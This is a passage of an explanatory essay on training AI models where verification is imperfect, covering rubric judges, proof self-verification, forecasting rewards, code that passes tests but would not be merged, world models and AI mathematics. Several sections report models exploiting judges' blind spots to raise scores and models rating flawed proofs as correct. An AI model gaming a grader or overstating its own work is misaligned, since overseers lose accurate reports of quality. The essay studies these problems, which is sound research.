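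The team's remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. Late in training, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science, so the method mostly slows the decline. A developer could get much of the same benefit by stopping at the peak, but the training judge's score doesn't show when the peak occurs. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token, so the team used it only for occasional checks.

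Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that is easier to obtain. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. The probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

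### Models that check their own proofs

A critic can point to the line where a proof fails, which is harder to do with an essay. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of criticism to train a model on proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a formal proof checker can't read directly.

The team began with 17,503 competition problems. An earlier model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatally flawed. The team then trained a verifier to criticize a proof and predict its score. But the verifier could predict a low score correctly while listing faults that did not exist. The mathematicians therefore scored the criticisms too, and the team trained a second verifier to judge whether the faults were real. After the team added this check to the first verifier's reward, the average quality of its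 criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the second verifier.

Finally, the team trained a model to write a proof and then grade it:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

If the proof is worthless and the model rates it as perfect, the reward is 0. The reward is 0.24 if the model instead describes the faults accurately, and 1 if it writes a correct proof and rates it as correct. Reporting faults accurately therefore raises the reward, but fixing them raises it more. Without such training, the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

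In the last two rounds of training, the verifiers labelled all the new proofs without human help. For the hardest problems, the final model kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 by their marking on the 2024 Putnam university competition, where the best human score was 90.

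Repeated checking works well when errors are independent. If one check has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, 64 independent checks will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never notices that kind of flaw, more checks don't help. The method also depended on mathematicians agreeing about what counts as a flaw. Editors often disagree about whether an essay's opening works, and a model trained on its own judgments of openings would mostly become more confident in those judgments.

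### Waiting for the outcome

Some questions that nobody can judge today, such as whether a court will block a merger, have a clear answer a few weeks later. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such outcomes. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells a platform for generating this kind of data.

The researchers avoided waiting for outcomes by using past events that took place after the model's training data ended. Qwen3-32B read news from before a cutoff date and gave a probability, p, that an event would happen. The reward was ln(p) if it happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. A forecast of 90% therefore earned −0.11 if the event happened and −2.3 if it didn't, and the model's expected reward was highest when it reported its actual estimate.

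The team trained the model on 5,120 events with four forecasts for each, or about 20,000 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

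| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 | |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 |

The original model was hardly better than someone who always answers 50%. Training halved its calibration error, which suggests that a good part of the gain came from learning how confident to be. That may take fewer examples than learning how the world works. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the gain from earlier work of this kind at 5 to 10%, and warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live questions instead of past ones, and reports that forecasts improved over consecutive days of training.

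Past events make good training data for forecasts because the forecast doesn't change the event. They are less useful for training models to give advice or set strategy, because a company's records show what happened under the plan it chose, but not what would have happened under the plan a model proposes. Somebody has to try the new plan to find out, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for many tasks such feedback exists only in the real economy.

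Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, can be partly checked, because citations are a delayed and imperfect measure of an idea's worth. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. A model then predicted from the titles and abstracts which paper had more. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, and from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data.

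The team then used this judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The model writes a group of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of the others it beats. Tong and colleagues report that the trained model's ideas have higher potential impact than those from baseline models, but this impact is predicted rather than measured from citations the ideas later received. Citations are also only a proxy for an idea's importance, since an important idea that its field ignores for ten years looks like a bad one until then.

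### A better test or more candidates?

When attempts are cheap and the test is imperfect, a developer can generate more candidates or improve the test. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) compares these options in drug discovery. Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold, even though laboratories became much better at making and screening molecules.

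Their model gives each candidate a test score and a true value. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, ρ, measures how well the test predicts the true value. They calculate the share of passing candidates that are actually good. For much of the range they studied, raising ρ by 0.1 improves this share more than testing ten times as many candidates does, and it can offset even a 100-fold difference in the number tested.

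A simpler calculation on the same assumptions gives a similar answer. If a developer tests n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that candidate's true value is on average ρ times the expected highest score among n. The table gives this value in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Candidates tested | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
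| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Let ρ be the correlation between a candidate's test score and its true quality. With 100 candidates, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate as much as testing about 7 times as many. With 10,000 candidates, it improves it as much as testing about 80 times as many. A better test matters more as attempts become easier and candidates more numerous, because each further tenfold increase in candidates adds less.

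Several weak tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In an example where a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth, Scannell and Bosley find that one test with a correlation of 0.9 with candidates' true quality yields a good candidate for every 14 screened. With two tests at 0.7, it takes 33 candidates to find a good one, and with three at 0.6, it takes 70.

These results come from a mathematical model, and drug companies rarely know the correlations for their own tests. The table's figures are also too optimistic for reinforcement learning, because they are calculated with a fixed ρ. An AI model changes the answers it proposes during training, and ρ falls as the model learns to produce answers that the judge overrates.

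### Code that passes the tests

Software tests are among the most reliable verifiers, but they are still a proxy for what programmers want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this gap on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real problems in open-source software. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

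The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the models' results so that a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

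METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor could. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. But newer models still fall short on stricter tests. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark whose tasks each took maintainers about 40 hours to prepare. A solution passes only if it has none of the faults that would make a maintainer reject it. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the benchmark's second version, from October 2026, the highest score in its comparison.

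Better verifiers of this kind are expensive. Mercor pays its experts an average of $85 an hour. At that rate, 40 hours of work costs $3,400, well above the $200 to $2,000 that developers usually pay for a practice task.

### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers could avoid many of these problems if training on mathematics and code also improved essays, research ideas and advice. This is plausible because noticing a contradiction or returning to a doubtful step is useful in any long piece of reasoning. There is some indirect evidence in the performance of GPT-5.4, which in its reasoning mode judged 81.6% of Tong and colleagues' paper pairs correctly without their training, nearly matching the model they had trained for the task. But this result is hard to attribute to practice on mathematics and code, because GPT-5.4 also differs from the smaller models in size and in the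 rest of its training.

Proofs are a harder test of the idea because they are close to the mathematics that models practise. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on problems with numerical answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The models became good at proofs only after training with a proof verifier. If skill at getting the right answer carries over only partly to explaining why it is right, it seems unlikely to carry over fully to business strategy.

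Results from other subjects are mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on mathematics, and one got better at many other tasks while the other got worse. Li and colleagues found gains from training on a single science question, but these were in subjects whose answers could be marked.

Evidence from coding is mixed on whether models that get better at passing tests also write better code. In METR's study, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed the tests on 60 to 63 of 95 problems, but GPT-5's code was of clearly lower quality than the Claude models' code. The step from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved quality, so test performance and quality can improve together, though the study doesn't show which part of Anthropic's training was responsible. The share of changes that maintainers would accept grew about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that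 passed the tests. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only the leading model at each date. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

Training with both exact checks and rubrics may work better than training with either alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment that used exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either reward alone, which suggests that practice on checkable problems does not fully carry over to open-ended ones.

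None of these results isolates the effect. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on mathematics and code alone, leave another copy unchanged, and ask experts to compare their essays or advice without knowing which copy wrote which. The evidence so far fits partial transfer, in which a model gets better at reasoning in general but doesn't learn what a good editor, doctor or maintainer would object to. The model probably still needs their judgments to learn that.

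## Which methods learn more from few real trials?

A developer who can run only a few real trials can train a model in a learned simulator, give it fuller feedback on each attempt, choose each trial more carefully, or let it work from documents and its own notes. These methods reduce the number of trials needed by using other resources, such as computation, recorded data or prior knowledge, so each method helps most in fields that already have plenty of the resource it uses.

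### Practice inside a world model

A world model predicts what will happen after a given action. An agent (a model that acts in an environment) first tries actions in the real environment, and a training program fits the world model to recordings of these trials. The agent then practises inside the world model, where each attempt requires only computation, and returns to the real environment for new recordings.

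DreamerV3, the subject of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first program to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Players must first gather materials and make a series of tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Rewards are rare in such a long task, but a world model can learn from every step because the program compares each prediction with what happened. DreamerV3 relied mainly on these predictions, and larger versions needed less play.

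Weeks of clumsy practice would still be too slow or dangerous for many robots. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on recordings alone. The recordings covered 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors, including every mouse movement and key press. A transformer first learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict when an action would complete a task, such as mining iron. Finally, the agent practised inside the transformer's simulation of the game. It received a reward when the transformer predicted that it had completed a task, and a penalty for straying too far from the way people play.

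In tests, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour games of real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, but it found a diamond in only seven (0.7%). An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained only to imitate the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent imitated 270,000 hours of video but rarely got beyond making sticks.

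Dreamer 4's world model also needed few recordings of actions, which are much scarcer than video. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it achieved 85 to 100% of the accuracy benefit of having them all, depending on the measure. However, its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, while finding a diamond depends on events many minutes earlier. Dreamer 4 also needs demonstrations, which don't exist for unsolved problems.

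*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns from very little live play, about two hours at each of 26 Atari games. Before each move, the program samples several actions, uses its world model to predict where they lead, and looks further ahead along the most promising ones. It plays the best action it finds and trains its move-choosing network to prefer that action. It also uses the latest world model to re-evaluate old recordings, so it can still learn from its early, poor play.

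The benchmark puts scores on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1:

normalized score = (program − random) ÷ (human − random)

| Game | Random | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
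| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

EfficientZero V2 averages 2.43 over the 26 games, but Breakout and Demon Attack account for more than 40% of that average. Its median is 1.29, and it beat the human score in 15 games.

It did worst in games such as Private Eye, where a detective has to search many places for clues and stolen goods. A world model can't reliably predict a reward the agent has never found, so planning helps little until the agent finds one by exploring. None of the other programs in the comparison reached 900 points in Private Eye either. Freeway is different, because the original EfficientZero scored 21.8 there.

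The EfficientZero V2 team tested the method only in games and simulated control tasks, and left robots to future work. They note that DreamerV3 has learned directly in real-world settings.

World models use computation to replace real trials with imagined ones. Byrnes would count these imagined trials, like repeated passes through a text, as practice when comparing programs with people, but a laboratory would pay only for the real trials.

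### Simulated environments for language-model agents

Developers usually train language models in real software environments, without a learned world model. A reader in the same discussion as Byrnes points out that shell commands and file edits take few resources to run, and that running them is more accurate than predicting the result. A simulator is more useful when the environment is slow, hard to reset or risky to experiment in, such as a live shopping site.

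In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built such a simulator, DreamGym, from a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on recorded sessions, along with another model's explanations of why each action had its effect. When an agent clicks a button, the simulator looks up similar recordings, reasons about what should happen and writes a short description of the next page. It also creates variations on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because those tasks are the most informative.

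The table shows success rates for one agent, also with 8 billion parameters. It trained with GRPO, the group-comparison method used for DeepSeek-R1, on online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld) and realistic websites (WebArena). An attempt often takes about ten steps, so 80,000 steps is roughly 8,000 attempts.

| Training | Steps in the real environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
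|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Chen and colleagues tested three agents with two training methods in each environment. Simulated practice followed by 5,000 real steps beat 80,000 real steps in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The zero in the table doesn't count the real recordings used to train the simulator. Agents trained in a simulator that learned from 10,000 recorded steps could already score above 50% on WebShop. WebArena remained very hard however the agents were trained. Skills carried over between the shopping site and the other websites, but much less to household tasks.

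More recent simulators cover more situations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a single model that imitates seven kinds of environment, including terminals and Android phones. It reports that agents that practiced in deliberately difficult simulated situations did better than agents trained only in real environments. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses old activity logs to build simulators of systems that developers can no longer access. Across several turns, actions that agents chose in these simulators worked in the real system more often than actions they chose in simpler simulators.

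According to *EnvSimBench* (2026), however, researchers have rarely checked whether language models simulate environments accurately enough for training. The benchmark tests how well models follow specified rules, and the paper says that environments with implicit rules need separate tests. Language models are trained on a lot of text about how websites work, but to simulate how a cell responds to a new compound, a laboratory may first need to run many of the experiments that the simulation was meant to replace.

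### Feedback that explains a failure

In ordinary RLVR, a program that crashes and a program that gives a slightly wrong answer both score 0. This pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, but the crash also produces an error message that identifies the faulty line. Several methods use such messages, or written criticism, to learn more from each attempt.

GEPA improves the prompts in an AI system and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a simple prompt and repeat four steps:

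1. Choose a prompt from the pool that has the best score on at least one test task, favouring prompts that lead on many.
2. Run it on a few practice tasks and collect the model's reasoning, the scores and any error messages or comments.
3. Have a language model diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same practice tasks, and add it to the pool if it does better.

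One of the original prompts told the model only to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA's version added that the query should target the information still missing. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

The next table compares GEPA with 24,000 rollouts of GRPO on a model with 8 billion parameters.

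| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
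| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times counts only the rollouts before GEPA found its best prompt. GEPA's largest gains came on the two document tasks, where the model seems to have lacked clear instructions more than ability. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where better instructions probably help less. GRPO might have improved further with more training, since 24,000 rollouts is a small budget for reinforcement learning.

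At Ginkgo's price of $149 per minibinder, 1,839 trials would cost about $274,000 and 24,000 would cost about $3.6 million. GEPA would save less time because it normally tests one new prompt before writing the next, so with a two-week assay it could try only 26 prompts a year.

Feedback can also guide changes to a model's parameters. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have a model attempt a problem, then put the feedback in its prompt and recalculate how probable each token of the original answer is. Each token gets its own advantage:

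advantage = ln(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

In one example, the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of the token that wrongly includes n from 80% to 20%. That token's advantage is then ln(0.25), or about −1.4, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have an advantage near zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage, including the correct ones.

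On recent programming contest problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. It can also learn before its first success, which GRPO can't do with right-or-wrong scores. One test of this used nine problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. With 2,750 attempts per problem, the method found a solution 53% of the time, compared with 42% for independent attempts. It reached 22% with about a third as many attempts as independent attempts required. The test included only problems that at least one of the methods had solved, so it doesn't show how often the method works on hard problems in general.

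The method depends on how well a model can use feedback in its prompt. It helped larger models most, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with it than with GRPO. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that models may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong. In a similar method from *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model revises its answer after reading a critique, then trains to give the improved answer on its first attempt.

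When a task has no exact test, a language model can diagnose what went wrong. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to build small web applications. A language-model judge checked each application against a rubric and identified the code that probably caused each fault. If the application scored below its group's average, training penalized that code three times as strongly as the rest. The model's pass rate rose from 26.9% to 41.3%, but this gain includes the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how many attempts the diagnoses saved.

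Almost all of this evidence comes from software and question answering, where a failure often leaves a readable explanation. A compiler can identify a faulty line, but a dead cell culture doesn't show which reagent killed it. A laboratory could measure more about each failed trial, such as whether a protein that didn't bind had formed at all, but a model would need to know enough biology to interpret the results.

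### Choosing the next trial

Bayesian optimization is a standard way to decide which experiment to run next. A statistical model predicts the result of every possible experiment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then chooses the experiment with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature that gives the highest yield. Before measuring anything, she expects yields of around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. She also assumes that similar temperatures give similar yields, with a correlation of 0.61 between yields at temperatures 10 °C apart and 0.14 between those 20 °C apart. She measures a yield of 40% at 30 °C and 60% at 50 °C, and assumes for simplicity that the measurements are exact.

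If μ is the predicted yield at a new temperature and σ is its uncertainty, the expected improvement on the current best of 60% is

EI = (μ − 60) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − 60) ÷ σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under it to the left of z.

| Temperature | Predicted yield (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 50.0% | 11.9 points | 1.3 points |
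| 55 °C | 59.7% | 9.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 60 °C | 56.9% | 15.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 70 °C | 51.6% | 19.8 points | 4.4 points |
| 80 °C | 50.1% | 20.0 points | 4.0 points |

The program chooses 60 °C. The predicted yield is higher at 55 °C, but that temperature is so close to an existing measurement that a big improvement is unlikely. The result at 80 °C is more uncertain, but nothing suggests that it will be good. If 60 °C turns out to give 72%, the program uses the same calculation and chooses 70 °C next.

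The method needs very little computation. It replaces trials with prior knowledge, mainly the assumption about how smoothly yield changes with temperature. If the yield has a narrow peak at 43 °C, the program may miss it. The method also becomes harder to use as the number of adjustable quantities grows. Six measurements cover 30 to 80 °C in steps of 10, but covering ten quantities equally finely would take 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

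Choosing training examples well can also reduce how many a model needs. In *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials*, Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2025, last revised October 2026) removed up to 99% of the training data for a materials problem. Their neural network predicts electron density at points on a fine grid from the positions of nearby atoms. The training data comes from quantum-mechanical simulations of aluminium, water and two alloys, which require heavy computation.

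The team compared ways of choosing which grid points to keep. Random selection worked surprisingly well. Keeping only the points hardest to learn failed badly once the team removed more than about half the data, because the remaining points no longer represented the whole material. The best method kept points at every level of difficulty. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) had introduced this method after finding that keeping only the "most important" examples could work worse than choosing at random.

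The table shows how much data the team could remove while keeping the error in the predicted energy below 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of accuracy in chemistry.

| Material | Random selection | All levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 99% | 99% |
| Water | 99% | 99% |
| Silicon–germanium–tin alloy | 90% | 99% |
| Chromium–iron–cobalt–nickel alloy | 40% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that so much of the data is redundant because electron density depends mostly on nearby atoms, and similar local arrangements recur. They describe each point with 236 to 295 numbers, but by most of their estimates the points vary in only about 65 to 90 independent ways.

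Redundancy in the data can also be a sign of slow learning. If a model's error falls as 1/D^0.1, where D is the amount of data, removing 90% of the data raises the error by only 26%, because the model was learning little from each additional example.

The study made training at least three times faster in most cases, but it didn't reduce the number of simulations. The team chose the points after the simulations had finished, and even a random 1% of points would probably include some from nearly every simulation. To save trials, a laboratory has to identify redundant experiments before running them. Hossain and colleagues suggest using quick, approximate calculations to choose which atomic arrangements to simulate accurately, but they haven't tested this.

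### Learning from documents and notes

A model can sometimes learn a new field without training, by reading about it and keeping notes. In an early experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD chip. The model could revise each program up to ten times after reading the errors, but on average its programs used 4% of the chip's capacity for vector arithmetic. Letting it look up passages in technical manuals raised the average to 16%.

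GEPA then looked up passages related to each error and wrote the lessons into its prompts, which raised the figure to 31%. A single prompt it produced this way reached 27% without the manuals, so GEPA had condensed much of what the model needed into one set of instructions. But the team used the same programming tasks for learning and testing, so the result doesn't show how well the prompts would work on new tasks.

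In-context learning replaces trials with prior knowledge and repeated computation, because the model must reprocess its notes each time it uses them. The prompt also has limited space. In tests on hard programming problems by Hübotter and colleagues, one version of the model kept feedback from earlier attempts in its prompt. The prompt filled up after roughly 800 to 1,000 attempts, and the program then discarded the oldest feedback. On the nine hardest problems, this version succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 42% for independent attempts. It did even worse when the prompt also included the failed answers, perhaps because they led the model to repeat its mistakes.

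Continual learning avoids this limit by storing new knowledge in the model's parameters as the model works, but training on a new task can damage older skills. Hübotter and colleagues measured this damage by training their model on programming problems and then testing it on other tasks.

| Training | Programming | Following format instructions | Creative writing | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
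| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Imitating answers written with feedback | 42.7 | 83.7 | 8.9 | 61.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 10.8 | 62.3 |
| Learning from feedback on its own answers | 48.8 | 83.2 | 11.1 | 62.9 |

Learning from feedback on its own answers improved the model's programming most and did the least damage overall, but the model's creative-writing score still fell by about a fifth. This was a single round of training on one kind of task. A research assistant that learned on the job would need many such rounds, so small losses could add up.

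One advantage of written notes over parameter changes is that a different model can use them. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts GEPA had written for the 8-billion-parameter model, without changing them. Its average score rose by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts GEPA had optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini. A laboratory that keeps written lessons from its experiments may not have to repeat every experiment when it switches to a newer model.

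## Is data efficiency what holds back open-ended discovery?

If data efficiency is the main limit on open-ended discovery, a model that learned from fewer trials would discover more than a model that was only better at tasks with plentiful data and practice.

Four other explanations could account for slow progress. Models may lack a kind of reasoning that discovery requires. There may be no way to tell good results from bad ones. The relevant facts may not be recorded anywhere. Or the experiments may take years, no matter who runs them. Each explanation predicts where AI should succeed and how it should compare with a human expert who has the same data and can run the same trials.

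| Explanation | AI should do well where | With the same data and trials, an expert should |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data efficiency | Trials are plentiful | Do better, until the AI gets many more trials |
| Missing reasoning ability | Known ideas are enough | Do better, however many trials the AI gets |
| No way to check results | A reliable test exists | Also struggle to show which results are right |
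| Missing data | Somebody has recorded the relevant facts | Fail too |
| Slow experiments | Each trial is quick | Take about as long |

Slow experiments and poor data efficiency are hard to tell apart because they multiply:

time to a discovery = number of successive rounds × time per round

If each round requires a two-week assay, a model that needs only ten rounds rather than 100 cuts the total time from almost four years to 20 weeks. But better learning can't shorten a single long round, such as a five-year survival trial.

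### Mathematics: many attempts or new ideas?

In mathematics, a computer can easily check a formal proof, much of the relevant knowledge is in print, and research doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. If AI still failed there, weak reasoning would be the most likely cause. But AI has made major progress in mathematics this year. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* traces that progress from May, when an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős, to October, when the company released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines in the formal language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof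 checkers.

A model can propose thousands of flawed arguments because the proof checker Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It would almost never write the whole proof correctly in a single attempt, but if it can check each step before moving on, it needs only about 2,000 attempts at individual steps. Easy checks along the way therefore make up for a lot of inefficiency. Somebody still has to choose steps that lead to the result, which may take new ideas.

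According to Alpöge's own note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge picked the general approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting. The argument descends from a method that Stepanov used on an easier version of the problem. That method relies on multiplicity, meaning that a solution can count more than once, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain about √X steps long for a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge expected that one line to astonish other mathematicians.

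A surprising choice like this doesn't look like the product of blind search, but it may still combine ideas that were already in the literature. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance thought the new proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was conceptually new. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to release it. The press accounts don't give the number of failed attempts, so it is unknown how much making many attempts contributed.

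Earlier results show the failures more clearly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that four mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Terence Tao, one of the four, described AI's record at the time as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Researchers can accept that many failures when each one takes a few hours of computing.

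Models can also solve problems whose solutions they haven't seen. In June 2026, a test called First Proof used ten problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not published, and experts graded the answers, according to Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven right. Because the solutions were unpublished, the system couldn't have simply recalled them, though it may have reused known techniques.

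AlphaEvolve also came close to an open-ended discovery. Five mathematicians wanted to know how complicated certain networks of permutations (orderings of a set of items) could become. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and wrote about 50 lines of code. When the mathematicians studied the code, they realized that some of these networks contained enormous hypercubes (cubes in many dimensions), a structure that specialists had overlooked for 50 years and that nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to find. But AlphaEvolve was optimizing a fixed score, and the mathematicians noticed that its answer contained something more interesting than the score.

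### A search that ran out of ideas

The search for unusual elliptic curves is a case where attempts are almost unlimited. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is the number of independent families of solutions in which x and y are both fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

People needed 18 years to raise the record rank from at least 28 to at least 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and the systems engineer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* prints part of the prompt. The prompt is quite simple and asks for a curve and 30 independent points on it, so a program can check the answer.

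Progress then slowed sharply. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the amateur number theorist Samuel Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10 billion billion curves. They have found three of rank at least 32, about one for every 3 billion billion curves. All the new records rely on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Li has since found several other surfaces that work, but nobody seems to have a method for producing ever higher ranks. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, had half-expected that if somebody had such a method, a new record would appear every week.

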